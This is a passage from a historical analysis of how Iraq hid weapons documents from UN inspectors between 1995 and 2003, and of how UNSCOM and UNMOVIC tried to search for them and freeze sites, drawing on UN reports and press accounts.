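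In that account, MIC Security learned of a huge store of weapons papers on 9 August but did not report it until late on 18 August. Meanwhile, the government was telling the UN that Kamel had hidden information and was inviting the inspectors back to receive it. It is hard to see why MIC Security would withhold the best evidence for the government's case. Iraq added that it had dismissed the security staff in October because of their close ties to Kamel. Loyalty to him might explain their silence, but it would also make them an odd choice to investigate his farm.

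Iraq's accounts of how the papers were found were also unconvincing. Ekeus told The Christian Science Monitor that officials first credited a girlfriend of Kamel's, then withdrew that claim and said an army officer had dreamed about the chicken farm. "We gave up at that stage," he said.

An internal Iraqi document also casts some doubt on the official story. The Iraqi Intelligence Service's *Report by the Director of Iraq's Intelligence Service* (1995) contains the findings of a secret committee that met on 28 August to discuss Kamel's conduct over the previous four years. The list of his offences includes building a personal following, sabotaging the economy and wasting money on two-level bridges. It does not include hiding a weapons archive from the president, although Iraq had been telling the UN for two weeks that he had concealed the programmes.

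This is only modest evidence, because the committee was mostly interested in American and Jordanian plots and its members may not have known about the farm. But they were writing for their own superiors and had no reason to leave out a serious betrayal. They also noted that Special Security had begun to monitor Kamel and his contacts before he fled, which would have made a private archive harder to keep.

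UNSCOM's rival theory was that Kamel's farm had stored weapons material earlier, probably in the July containers, but did not hold the papers on 8 August. High-level defectors said the papers were at several places around Baghdad that day, including homes associated with senior officials. UNSCOM suggested that Special Security then collected them, brought them to the farm and spent until 18 August sorting out which to give the inspectors and which to keep.

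The theory explained the trucks, the manager's arrest and the gaps in the collection. But no inspector had seen anyone sort the papers, and UNSCOM told the Council that it lacked the evidence to be certain. Iraq also would not supply a report on its investigation of the farm. It denied that any investigation had taken place, although it had already told UNSCOM that MIC Security had carried one out.

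### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group traced the papers' route, apparently with help from people who had handled them. It found that after Iraq's first declaration in April 1991, Kamel had ordered weapons establishments to gather their technical documents. On two or three occasions in April and May, MIC security officers drove truckloads of the documents to a meeting point in Baghdad and handed the trucks over to Special Security and the Special Republican Guard. Iraqi officials had told UNSCOM in 1995 that this happened in the summer.

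A separate operation hid the papers of PC-3. Security staff kept them for a time at Duluiyah and Tarmiyah and loaded some into a railway wagon that shuttled between Baghdad and Hadithah in western Iraq. The documents then went to the Baghdad house of a Special Republican Guard officer. In 1993 Colonel Walid Hamid Tawfiq, the Guard's chief of staff, moved them to another safe house near the Republican Palace.

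When Kamel fled, Qusay called Walid in and questioned him about the documents. Walid soon received orders to get them out of Baghdad. He took them in seven to nine trucks to a farm near Aqarquf, west of the city, where they stayed for several days until his former commander told him to burn them. In nearly two days, his men burned about a quarter of them.

Then the head of a Special Security directorate told Walid to stop and take the rest to Salman Pak, south of Baghdad. Guides led the convoy from there to Kamel's farm in the middle of the night, and men in civilian clothes directed the unloading, which ended by seven in the morning. Another convoy brought aluminium and special steel for gas centrifuges. The Guard had been moving these metals around outside Baghdad to avoid inspectors. The group said someone had the "bright idea" of using the papers to incriminate Kamel.

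In 1995, the inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as though someone had thrown dirt on the boxes to make it look as if they had been there for years.

The group's account is much more convincing than Iraq's. It matches what the farm manager said about Special Security and what Kamel said about the farm, and it explains the pebbles. Some of it may come from men with reasons to shift blame, but Walid's part in burning the papers was unflattering to him. The account leaves some room for Iraq's claim that Kamel ran the operation, because he had once controlled both Special Security and the Special Republican Guard. Qusay, the president's son, may not have known exactly where the documents were, since he had to ask Walid about them, but he knew whom to ask.

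UNSCOM was therefore right that the security services had planted the papers, but probably wrong about when. On 8 August Walid's documents were in Baghdad or had just left. They then spent several days at Aqarquf, so they cannot have been in the boxes photographed on 9 August. Those boxes may have come from one of the other stores that the defectors described, or may have had nothing to do with weapons. Walid's convoy could even have arrived on the night of 19 August, after the last photograph, which would explain why the yard looked empty. The group gives no date for the delivery.

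The fire could also explain the gaps. If Walid's men burned a quarter of the collection and the 680,000 pages were what remained, they destroyed about 227,000 of about 907,000 pages. These estimates are rough because nobody counted the pages before the fire and some of the papers at the farm may have come from elsewhere.

Some of the missing manuals and drawings may have burned in the fire, although UNSCOM assumed that Iraq had kept them. The gaps were in particular subjects, which looks like deliberate selection. But each establishment had packed its own papers, so men burning whole boxes could have destroyed most of the record on one subject without intending to.

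Even if Iraq's duty to preserve documents was only implied, it covered the burned papers, because UNSCOM had been asking for such records at every opportunity for four years.

The fire cannot explain the missing central records. The 1991 order went to the directors of weapons sites, so the archive may never have included the files of the MIC's head office or the Ministry of Defence. Senior Iraqi officials indicated in 1995 that the ministry's records were still intact and detailed. According to the December 1995 United Nations report, Ekeus told Iraq in November that it was still withholding the most important papers.

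Microfiche made it even harder to know what Iraq still had. A state that hands over a blueprint may have kept a copy, which is not a concern when inspectors confiscate a machine tool. Iraq had admitted to copying documents, and Kamel said that two leading weapons scientists had a lot of information on microfiche.

Iraq's later actions disproved its claim that the farm had contained everything it had kept. In 1996 the leadership made weapons scientists sign an agreement to turn in any documents they had at home or face possible execution. In 1997 Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the new minister in charge of the MIC, ordered his employees to certify that they had no such papers or equipment. His scientists gave up rooms full of documents, which the MIC passed to the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi office that dealt with the inspectors. Huwaysh told the Iraq Survey Group that he was not sure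 what the directorate had done with them.

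## The search for the people doing the hiding, 1996 to 1998

After the chicken-farm find of August 1995, UNSCOM concluded that senior Iraqis had run a concealment programme for more than four years without the inspectors detecting it. If someone kept moving the evidence, a fruitless search of a factory or depot showed only that the evidence was not there at the time. From March 1996, inspectors also searched the headquarters and barracks of the security bodies they suspected of moving it.

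UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997) says these searches were meant to establish whether Iraq had by then revealed everything it had held back in 1991, and whether the people who had hidden it were still at work. The second question also affected long-term monitoring, because a camera in a declared factory is of little use if an unknown unit can move the work elsewhere.

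### Why UNSCOM suspected the security services

Iraq maintained that it had dismantled its hiding arrangements in late 1991 and that Hussein Kamel had carried on alone until he fled, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998). Kamel could have been behind a project UNSCOM knew about, in which Iraq tried in 1993 and 1994 to copy missile gyroscopes, the instruments that keep a missile on course, using staff and workshops that UNSCOM was monitoring.

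In November 1995, three months after Kamel left, UNSCOM learned that Iraq had also been secretly buying guidance equipment abroad. Iraq may have placed the orders while he was still in charge, but it had not volunteered this information in August. It first denied any involvement and then admitted receiving some of the parts, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (October 1996).

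UNSCOM explained in January 1999 that it had worked out who might be responsible by considering what hiding weapons involved. Someone had to know which parts were worth keeping. This pointed to the MIC, and Iraq accepted that conclusion. Buying abroad required front companies, which the Iraqi Intelligence Service had run in the 1980s. Moving the goods required trusted drivers, and aerial images from 1991 showed Special Republican Guard vehicles carrying nuclear equipment. UNSCOM thought the Special Security Organization directed the whole operation, partly because its officers had seized the chicken farm before the inspectors saw it.

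Nikita Smidovich, the Russian official who had taken notes at the interview with Kamel, led the early searches. Robert Fisk of The Independent reported in February 1998 that Smidovich had noticed the same Iraqi commanders at different sensitive sites. Aerial photographs showed trucks leaving by the back gates while he waited at the front. Later photographs showed that some of the trucks had the same number plates as trucks the inspectors had seen elsewhere.

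*Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996) describes a typical no-notice inspection, drawing on Tucker's time as a UNSCOM inspector. The team studied a map of the site based on aerial photographs from a U-2, a high-altitude surveillance plane on loan from the United States. It took a roundabout route so that its Iraqi escorts could not guess the destination. On arrival, the team told the staff not to leave, and helicopters watched the perimeter.

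### Five delays in March 1996

The first of these inspections ran from 8 to 17 March 1996. The team had more than 50 members and 16 vehicles, so it could cover a site's exits far better than the six or so inspectors at Falluja in 1991. It visited 14 sites, and Iraq kept it waiting at five of them.

| Date | Site | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Ministry of Irrigation | More than 17 hours |
| 11 March | Republican Guard training institute | 12 hours |
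| 14 March | Two sites outside Baghdad | About 3 hours each |
| 15 March | Republican Guard site | 4 hours |

The inspectors found no banned items at these sites. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996), issued that April, concluded that the delays had made it harder to judge whether weapons or documents had been there when the team arrived. According to a chronology by the Washington Institute, a US research organisation, inspectors who entered one site a day late reported that all the important documents had been removed. UNSCOM did not claim this in its April report, so it is safer to treat the removal as possible but unproven.

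In *Letter dated 17 March 1996 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, Hamdoon (1996) passed Tariq Aziz's explanation on to the Security Council. Aziz wrote that 104 inspection teams had come since 1992 without asking to enter headquarters of this kind, so officials had to decide how to respond. The team had asked to enter the ministry at nine on a Friday evening, during the weekend, and someone had to fetch the keys and the person in charge.

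This reasonably explains some of the wait on 8 March, but not why Iraq needed 12 hours on 11 March, which was a Monday. On 15 March the team got in only after saying it was ready to give up and leave, which suggests that finding the keys was not the main difficulty.

Aziz also argued that it was "not realistic" to suspect that anyone had removed or burned evidence during the delays. Inspectors had surrounded each site, and helicopters had photographed it with only two breaks of 20 to 30 minutes. He added that inspectors could easily tell whether someone had burned documents.

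His argument is strong for missiles and launchers, which the team had said it was looking for, but weak for papers. The team was also looking for large boxes of documents, and ministry staff could have hidden the contents of a box inside the building, or burned them beyond reading, without any truck leaving.

### The agreement on sensitive sites

In June 1996 Iraq refused to let another team under Smidovich into five Republican Guard facilities in and around Baghdad, according to Reuters' *Iraq agrees to grant United Nations arms experts immediate access*. During the standoffs, which UNSCOM described as lengthy, the U-2 photographed vehicles moving at Special Security and Special Republican Guard facilities next to presidential areas. UNSCOM took this as a sign that Iraq was moving evidence.

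The Security Council demanded immediate access on 12 June. Ekeus then went to Baghdad and reached an agreement with Aziz on 22 June. According to the Washington Institute's summary, Iraq promised access to all sites, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns. The two sides also made concealment a priority for joint work, although Iraq had previously refused to discuss it.

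Ekeus issued rules called the "modalities for inspection of sensitive sites". When a team arrived, Iraq could declare the site sensitive. The team then waited for a senior Iraqi official before sending in a small party, which had four members during a September 1997 inspection. In return, Iraq had to freeze all movement inside the site from the moment it made the declaration.

The freeze required that evidence at a site be preserved, and UNSCOM treated it as covering files, which the 1991 resolutions had not clearly protected. But it began only when inspectors reached the gate, and the site's own guards had to enforce it. If the guards had something to hide, the required wait for the senior official gave them time to hide it.

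The Independent reported that Iraq blocked a team at a site outside Baghdad less than a month after promising access. UNSCOM sent three more missions that year to interview people and discuss missing documents, but made little progress.

### Papers burned during a 50-minute wait

The disputes grew worse in 1997. On 10 and 12 June Iraq kept inspectors out of three sites, and officials said they were acting on orders from the highest authority. UNSCOM had asked to speak to 18 people and could interview only one. Butler replaced Ekeus as head of UNSCOM on 1 July.

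In September a team looking for evidence of chemical and biological weapons inspected a series of military sites. On 13 September Iraq declared one of them sensitive but did not stop movement inside it. When an inspector in a UNSCOM helicopter tried to photograph vehicles, Iraqi personnel on board manhandled him. The four inspectors who went into the site saw evidence that someone had moved or removed documents. Two days later Iraq again failed to freeze movement at a site.

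Butler protested. On 17 September Aziz replied that the incidents were small and unintended, and that he had given instructions to follow the rules. The same day the team reached a building that Iraq declared sensitive, in central Baghdad. The inspectors waited 50 minutes for a senior official. From outside, they saw and videotaped people moving files, burning documents and emptying bins of ash into a nearby river.

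This is the best direct evidence from the period that Iraq destroyed papers to keep them from inspectors. The inspectors recorded this as it happened, and there is no innocent reason to burn files while a search team waits outside. But the burning does not show that the files were about weapons. A security office might also burn lists of informants or details of the president's protection to keep inspectors from seeing them, and UNSCOM acknowledged that it could not know what Iraq had hidden or destroyed.

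The team waited 50 minutes because the rules required an official to be present. The delay was much shorter than the 17 hours at the Ministry of Irrigation, but still long enough for Iraq to remove documents. Scott Ritter, a former US marine who had taken over the concealment teams from Smidovich, argued that any delay could make an inspection futile and let Iraq say there had been nothing to find. Frey reported his view after Ritter resigned from UNSCOM in August 1998.

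Between 27 September and 1 October, Iraqi officials stopped teams on the road to three more sites, saying the sites were presidential or residential and therefore closed to inspectors. Butler abandoned all three inspections because the delay had spoiled them.

These confrontations were exceptions. In the six months to October 1997, visiting teams carried out more than 170 site inspections and resident teams more than 700, and Butler reported that Iraq had not hindered most of them. The confrontations occurred mainly at sites connected with security, which could equally mean that the security services were hiding weapons material, as UNSCOM believed, or that the government kept ordinary secrets there.

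### Equipment moved out of camera view

On 29 October 1997 Iraq announced that it would no longer accept Americans on inspection teams. From 3 November it turned away teams that included them, and UNSCOM refused to work without them. On 5 November Butler wrote to the Security Council that Iraq had moved significant pieces of "dual-capable" equipment, which had both civilian and weapons uses, out of sight of UNSCOM's cameras. The Los Angeles Times' *Official Suspects Iraq of Using Halt in Inspections to Hide Equipment* reported his letter the next day. Butler also said that Iraq seemed to have tampered with cameras.

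Iraq admitted moving the equipment but denied tampering. It said it wanted to protect the machines from American air strikes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Standoff Gives Saddam Time to Play a Weapons Shell Game*. This was plausible, since a country expecting air strikes has good reason to disperse its best machines, but the monitoring plan required Iraq to tell UNSCOM before moving them.

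Iraq expelled the American inspectors on 13 November, and UNSCOM withdrew most of the others. Monitoring resumed on 22 November, after a gap of almost three weeks, once Russia had helped to arrange the inspectors' return. Butler then asked about the items that had been moved, and Iraq answered that he did not need the information. If Iraq had moved the equipment only to protect it, explaining afterwards where it had been would have done Iraq little harm.

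On 26 November inspectors found that someone had cut the power cables to the cameras at one site. Iraqi officials blamed a psychopath.

UNSCOM ran several inspections to find out what had happened during the three weeks without cameras. In January 1998 Butler reported that they had found no direct evidence that Iraq had used the equipment for banned work. Once the equipment was back in place, inspectors could check that it was there, but they had no recording of what Iraq had done with it during those weeks.

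### From paper to disks

Officials also worried that Iraq had used those weeks to scatter computer disks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Hiding Arms Data on Computers Made in America*, published that November, Iraqi scientists were moving weapons information from paper to disks that were easy to disperse. They were also reportedly using computers to run missile simulations and design nuclear warheads. One inspector told the newspaper that a stack of papers would fit on a couple of disks.

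The newspaper relied mostly on unnamed US and UN officials and did not describe any particular disk that inspectors had recovered. But the officials' general claim is credible. Kamel had told inspectors in 1995 that the Special Guards were hiding computer disks on the nuclear programme, and UNSCOM later reported that its teams regularly found purged computers, missing files and cleared rooms at sites.

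UNSCOM responded by adding computer specialists to its teams. They searched hard drives for files that someone had copied to a disk and then erased. This can work because deleting a file usually removes only the record of its location, and the contents stay on the drive until new data overwrites them. Inspectors called this the "Oliver North problem", after a 1980s White House aide. He shredded documents about a secret arms deal, but investigators found the information on a computer system.

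The specialists could recover information only if the computer was still there and nobody had wiped it thoroughly. A disk in someone's pocket was harder to find than a box of papers, and helicopters over the site would not help inspectors find it. In its 1999 report, UNSCOM expected to rely more on document and computer searches if Iraq's missile declarations became less reliable.

### The air force document

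In February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad and ended a four-month crisis over access. Iraq again promised to cooperate fully, and Annan agreed to special procedures for eight presidential sites. UNSCOM had expanded its rules for sensitive sites, and in March a team investigating concealment entered every place it asked to see, including the Ministry of Defence. Butler reported that the new rules had worked.

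The improvement did not last. In July 1998 a team searching the Iraqi air force headquarters for information on chemical and biological weapons found a document that listed the "special weapons" Iraq had used in the war with Iran. Iraqi officials immediately took the document from the chief inspector, and Iraq did not return it despite the Security Council's demand.

Before Iraq took the document back, members of the team had recorded some of its figures, which indicated that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the war than it had declared. UNSCOM concluded that this invalidated the starting point of its accounts for chemical weapons. If Iraq had dropped fewer bombs by 1988, it should have had more left in 1991.

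The document did not prove that Iraq still had 6,000 chemical bombs in 1998, because it might have been incomplete or the bombs might have been among the munitions that Iraq had secretly destroyed. But the discrepancy was too large for UNSCOM to ignore, and only the full document could show how the air force had arrived at its totals.

As in September 1991, Iraqi officials took records that inspectors had already found. By 1998, however, the Security Council was more divided, and Iraq did not return the document when the Council demanded it.

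### Iraq's case against the searches

In a presentation to members of the Security Council on 2 June 1998, Iraq's foreign minister, Mohammed Saeed Al-Sahaf, complained that the theory of concealment had become "the only dynamic governing the work of UNSCOM". His colleague Amir al-Saadi said the investigators had started from theories, invented scenarios to fit them, then looked for proof and found "nothing".

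For example, al-Saadi said that UNSCOM's concealment section had written a paper claiming that Iraq was hiding up to 25 operational missiles, one or two launchers and perhaps an imported nuclear bomb. The section had also suspected that nuclear material was hidden on farms and in a church and a monastery near Baghdad. He said that IAEA inspectors had searched these places against their better judgement and that the information had proved wrong.

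Al-Saadi thought the searches were meant to provoke. He accused the investigators of exploiting Iraq's sensitivity about its security and dignity, so that they "moved with sickening repetition from one crisis to another". Each crisis produced another resolution against Iraq, and the last had brought American forces to the Gulf.

Al-Saadi was largely right about the weapons themselves. UNSCOM had already accounted for all but two of Iraq's imported Scuds, so a hidden force of 25 was unlikely unless Iraq had built missiles of its own. In October 1997 UNSCOM said inspectors with full access were "highly likely" to discover banned items, but the searches after 2003 found no stockpile.

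His claim that UNSCOM ironically set up the section in June 1996, just when Iraq had begun to cooperate fully, is less convincing. Iraq's secret purchase of missile parts had come to light only seven months earlier. Iraq had also moved 197 pieces of glass equipment for making chemical weapons out of its main chemical weapons plant before the inspectors came in 1991. It kept moving this equipment around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996, after it had promised to reveal everything, which supports the concealment theory. UNSCOM supervised the equipment's destruction in 1997.

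The charge of provocation is hard to judge because any effective search of a security service would have looked provocative. UNSCOM conceded in 1999 that the friction was "in some ways understandable" because the sites were so sensitive.

### Spying through the inspections

Iraq also said that the inspectors were spying for its enemies. In a letter of 29 October 1997, which the United Nations (1997) circulated, Aziz called UNSCOM "influenced by America". He repeated a proposal to replace the American U-2 with an Iraqi plane under UNSCOM's control or a plane from a neutral country. An Iraqi plane would have been a poor substitute because Iraq would have known in advance where it would fly, but using a neutral country's plane was a more reasonable idea.

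UNSCOM depended heavily on a few governments, which lent it inspectors, paid those inspectors, and gave it satellite pictures and reports from defectors. Before each U-2 flight, UNSCOM told the US government which places it wanted photographed. Tucker wrote that inspectors had instructions not to take orders from their governments, but that national interests influenced many of them, perhaps unconsciously. UN sources privately admitted to Fisk that they could not guarantee the Americans would keep UNSCOM's information from Israel.

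Part of Iraq's accusation proved correct. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. American technicians had hidden antennas in the relay stations that carried pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. UNMOVIC later wrote of a "strong perception" that its predecessor was compromised and under the influence of the United States and, perhaps to a lesser degree, Britain.

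Iraq had hidden weapons, equipment and documents, and UNSCOM had its own reasons to look for the people who had done it. But the Special Republican Guard and Special Security also protected Saddam Hussein, so information about their offices, vehicles and commanders could help a foreign government find him as well as help an inspector find a missing archive. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct these searches even if the buildings held nothing about weapons, so its obstruction was weaker evidence that it was hiding them.

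UNMOVIC concluded that an inspectorate must be independent and be seen as independent. It employed its headquarters staff and inspectors on UN contracts instead of borrowing them from governments.

### What the searches produced

In September 1997, after some 15 months of denial, Iraq admitted to inspectors that members of the Special Republican Guard had helped look after hidden weapons material and that the Iraqi Intelligence Service had taken part in secret purchases. That month inspectors also obtained a Special Security document about biological work that could have had civilian or military uses. In March 1998 they obtained the Al-Farouk factory's paper about moving and destroying documents.

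By the end of 1998 several sources had told UNSCOM that a small committee under Abed Hamid Mahmud, Saddam's presidential secretary, was making the main decisions about concealment. They said the committee directed a unit that moved and guarded the hidden items, while Special Security tracked the inspectors. The sources differed on minor details but agreed on the main points, which made the claim more credible, though defectors and other informants can repeat the same rumours.

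The searches of presidential sites produced less. Inspectors and diplomats surveyed all eight between 25 March and 4 April 1998 with Iraq's full cooperation. But Iraq had known for weeks that they were coming, so they could learn about the buildings and perimeters and very little about what had been there before.

In its 1998 briefing, as published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, UNSCOM called its inspections on concealment "inconclusive" and said that they had come at "considerable political cost", though they had yielded circumstantial information that reinforced its concerns. In January 1999 it added that Iraq would ultimately block such inspections rather than let inspectors find banned material.

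The search also took time away from other work. The excavations of 1997 had settled most of the questions about imported missiles and launchers, but during the crisis that followed, UNSCOM reported virtually no progress in verifying disarmament. Iraq caused much of this lack of progress by expelling inspectors and closing sites.

### UNSCOM's withdrawal in December 1998

On 5 August 1998 Iraq halted UNSCOM's disarmament work, which the Security Council called a "totally unacceptable contravention of its obligations" (UNSCOM 1998). On 31 October Iraq also stopped the monitoring, but on 14 November it reversed both decisions and promised full cooperation.

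Butler tested Iraq's promise to cooperate with a new round of inspections, including another search for evidence of concealment. In a letter to Annan on 15 December (Butler 1998, in *The Iraq Crisis*), he reported that Iraq had not cooperated fully and that UNSCOM could not carry out its disarmament work. Aziz had written the day before that Iraq had cooperated, and complained that a large UNSCOM team investigating concealment had arrived without the agreed notice and behaved provocatively.

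The inspectors left Iraq shortly before American and British forces began four days of air strikes in mid-December, according to IPS's *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work* (1999). Disarmament Diplomacy's *Diplomatic Attempts Begin to Resuscitate Iraq-UN Cooperation* (1999) reported that Iraq then declared that UNSCOM would never work there again. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC a year later, but the new inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002. For almost four years, Iraqi officials could move or destroy records with no UN team there to see it.

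## The power to freeze a site and the papers kept in private homes, 2002 to 2003

Under the 1996 rules for sensitive sites, only Iraqi guards could enforce a freeze, and people had burned papers while inspectors waited outside. In August 2002, as the United States threatened to invade Iraq, *Iraq A New Approach* (2002), a collection from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, proposed sending the inspectors back, backed by an army. Ekeus, Gallucci and other former inspectors took part in the Carnegie discussions that led to the collection.

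### Inspections backed by troops

Jessica Mathews, the endowment's president, presented the plan as a middle course between leaving Iraq uninspected and invading it. The Security Council would create an "Inspections Implementation Force" strong enough to get a team into any site at any time. The United States would promise not to invade as long as the inspections were working, but the promise would lapse if Iraq obstructed them.

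Charles Boyd, a retired US Air Force general, wrote the military part. He wanted to stop Iraq from clearing a site before inspectors arrived or keeping them out when they did. He wrote that true surprise had not been routine for UNSCOM and now had to become the standard.

In Boyd's plan, the head of UNMOVIC would choose a site without asking New York and decide whether the team needed troops. If it did, the force's commander would tell Iraq where, and for how long, it could not fly military aircraft or assemble or move ground forces. The commander could attack any unit that broke the ban and the base it had come from.

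Mathews described these "no-fly" and "no-drive" zones as lying near the site, but Boyd wanted them to cover the whole surrounding region. His aircraft would have to be able to close two-thirds of Iraq for up to 24 hours. Foreign air patrols already kept Iraq out of 60 percent of its airspace, and Boyd thought the job would take two to three times as many aircraft and people. On the ground he suggested:

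- an armoured cavalry regiment on the Jordanian border
- one or two air-mobile brigades in eastern Turkey
- at least two more brigades in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, with enough infrastructure to support a much larger force
- riot-control units, in case Iraq sent a crowd to block a team

The plan suited missiles and heavy equipment much better than documents. It could have stopped an army convoy like the one that left Falluja by an unwatched exit in June 1991, but the ban applied to Iraq's armed forces, so an official could still have driven off with a box of files in a private car. Boyd would also have let the head of UNMOVIC withdraw a team and have aircraft bomb the site instead, which would have burned any records inside.

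### What Resolution 1441 allowed

The United States and Britain used part of this idea in an early draft of a new resolution. The draft let inspectors declare "no-fly/no-drive zones" and "exclusion zones". Under a clause in square brackets, which usually mark wording still open, UN forces or member states would enforce the zones. The two governments showed the draft to other Council members but never formally tabled it. CASI, a British group that campaigned against the sanctions, later published it.

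The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441 (2002)*, as adopted on 8 November 2002, kept the exclusion zones but left out the enforcement clause. Under paragraph 7, UNMOVIC and the IAEA could declare a zone "for the purposes of freezing a site to be inspected", including surrounding areas and transit corridors. Iraq then had to suspend ground and air movement "so that nothing is changed in or taken out of" the site.

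| Arrangement | Who starts the freeze | What has to stop | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive-site rules, 1996 | Iraq, by calling a site sensitive | Movement inside the site | The site's own guards |
| Carnegie proposal, August 2002 | The head of UNMOVIC | Military movement across a region | Foreign troops and aircraft |
| US-British draft, autumn 2002 | Inspectors | Flying and driving in the zone | UN forces or member states, in brackets |
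| Resolution 1441, November 2002 | Inspectors | Ground and air movement in and around the site | Iraq |

Inspectors did not need anyone's permission to use this power, and paragraph 7 set no limit on the size or duration of a zone. The power applied to civilians as well as soldiers. The ban on changing anything also covered burning a file inside the building, which a rule about vehicles alone would not have covered. Paragraph 7 overrode earlier understandings with Iraq, including the special procedures for the eight presidential sites.

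The words "to be inspected" suggest that inspectors could freeze a site before they reached it. But doing so would have told Iraq where they were going before anyone was there to check whether the guards obeyed. In practice, a freeze was useful only once inspectors or their helicopters could watch the site.

Paragraph 6 of the resolution gave binding force to a letter that Hans Blix, by then head of UNMOVIC, and Mohamed ElBaradei, his successor at the IAEA, had sent to Amir al-Saadi on 8 October. The letter required Iraq to ensure that "no proscribed material, equipment, records or other relevant items" were destroyed, except at the inspectors' request and in their presence. The 1991 resolutions had named only material and equipment, so this was the first express duty to preserve records. Inspectors also gained a clear right to seize documents and take them abroad, which settled the old question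 of whether they could keep originals.

The wording left some room for argument. A manual for making nerve agent is clearly a "proscribed" record, while an invoice for laboratory glass may not be. But "other relevant items" suggests that the rule covered anything relevant, which would include the invoice. A more serious gap was that the letter banned destroying records but not moving them. Outside an exclusion zone, an official who took a file from a ministry to a house broke neither rule, though hiding it there would have breached Iraq's duty to give inspectors access to all its records.

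### Freezes in practice

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002. On 3 December a joint UNMOVIC and IAEA team arrived unannounced at the Sijood presidential site in Baghdad. According to the IAEA's *News Update on Iraq Inspections* (2002), the team got in within a few minutes. The inspectors froze the site, so nobody could leave until the inspection was over, but senior Iraqi officials could enter. In the 1990s inspectors often had to wait outside for such an official to arrive.

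A much larger freeze followed on 5 January 2003. Inspectors came to search a chemical research company in a gated Baghdad complex of about ten government buildings and some apartment blocks. CBS News' *Tempers Flare Over Latest Inspections* described freezing the area as their usual practice. The inspectors kept hundreds of people inside for hours and looked through women's shopping bags. One woman said her daughter had to go to hospital.

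Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Mohammed al-Douri, was among those stuck. He had come to see General Hossam Mohammed Amin, whose office in the same complex dealt with the inspectors. Amin told reporters that al-Douri had come for ten minutes and stayed six hours, according to an AFP report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

Amin argued that the inspectors should have restricted movement only at the company itself, but the resolution expressly allowed them to include surrounding areas. Still, the freeze burdened people who had nothing to do with weapons, which limits how often inspectors can freeze a busy district without losing public support.

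Amin also said he had raised no objection because he did not want to give Washington a pretext for war. The Council had dropped the troops from its draft, but American forces were gathering in the region, and fear of them had some of the same effect. A freeze that relies on the inspected state's own guards is likely to be weaker without such a threat.

Neither the IAEA nor the news reports mention a formal declaration of an exclusion zone, so the inspectors may only have told people to stay where they were. In *An Update on Inspection*, his briefing to the Security Council on 27 January, Blix (2003) said UNMOVIC's eight helicopters were already "invaluable" for freezing large sites because their crews could watch traffic in and around the sites. The U-2 could have watched a wider area, but Iraq refused its flights until 10 February.

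By the end of February, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) says that all of them were conducted without notice and reports no convincing evidence that Iraq knew of any in advance. Access was almost always prompt, so Iraqi officials had very little time to clear a building after a team arrived. It is harder to tell what the freezes prevented, because the result looks the same whether a freeze deterred someone from removing evidence or there was nothing to remove.

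Iraq also gave UNMOVIC the air force document that officials had taken from an inspector in 1998. It recorded 13,000 chemical bombs dropped between 1983 and 1988, while Iraq had declared 19,500. The gap was slightly larger than the inspectors' notes had indicated.

### The box in a physicist's house

On 16 January 2003 inspectors made their first unannounced visits to private homes. They searched the Baghdad houses of two scientists who were neighbours, Faleh Hassan and Shaker al-Jabouri. Dawn reported al-Jabouri's complaint that the inspectors had looked under the mattresses and in the refrigerator. They found a box of documents at Hassan's house.

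Hassan, a 55-year-old physicist, had once worked for the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission and now ran Al-Razi, a factory that developed lasers for the military. Most of the papers were about laser physics or using lasers to enrich uranium. A laser tuned to a precise colour affects atoms of uranium-235 but not the heavier uranium-238, so the two can be separated.

Blix told the Security Council that there were "some 3,000 pages". The IAEA (2003) reported to the Council on the same day that there were 2,000, some of them marked as classified. The lower figure is probably better, because the IAEA was analysing the papers and the US government also used that figure.

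Hassan said he had kept the papers because he was a scientist and they could help his students, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Inspector documents point to failed nuclear fuel efforts*. He added that Iraq had cancelled its laser enrichment programme in 1988, that he had never worked on it, and that Iraq had declared the experiments to the UN in 1991. He also accused the inspectors of using mafia methods. Dawn reported him as saying that an American inspector waited until the Iraqi minder left the room, then suggested Hassan could leave the country by pretending to take his wife abroad for treatment.

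The Iraqi government said that research staff sometimes took work home. Blix doubted this explanation and told the Council that the case might not be isolated and that documents were being placed in homes deliberately, "to make discovery difficult". He warned that any further sign of hidden papers would be serious and that there could be "no sanctuaries" for them.

ElBaradei was more cautious, telling the Council that the box looked like one scientist's papers collected over 30 years and that it was impossible to judge whether anyone had hidden it, according to the Iraq Inquiry. In February the US government showed the Council a slide that called the find "dramatic confirmation" of reports that Iraq was hiding documents. The slide also credited intelligence for the search (White House, 2003).

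The contents support Hassan's account, because a government choosing what to hide would probably have picked something more useful. UN officials told The Independent that Iraq's laser work had failed and that the country had largely abandoned the method by 1987. After a detailed review, the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) concluded that nothing in the papers changed the agency's view of the programme or pointed to laser enrichment research after 1991.

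Blix still had grounds for suspicion. Kamel had said in 1995 that weapons staff had instructions to take documents home, and some of Hassan's pages were marked classified. If the 1996 order to surrender papers kept at home covered Hassan, he either risked execution or had permission to keep the box. The case shows that papers about a banned programme could stay in a private house for years, but it is weak evidence that Iraq had a policy of putting them there.

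The IAEA urged Iraq to find any other papers that individuals had kept. Iraq appointed a commission under Amer Rashid, with power to search private houses. As a former head of the MIC, Rashid knew better than most what papers might exist, but the inspectors could not know whether his searchers handed over everything they found.

### The barrel in Obeidi's garden

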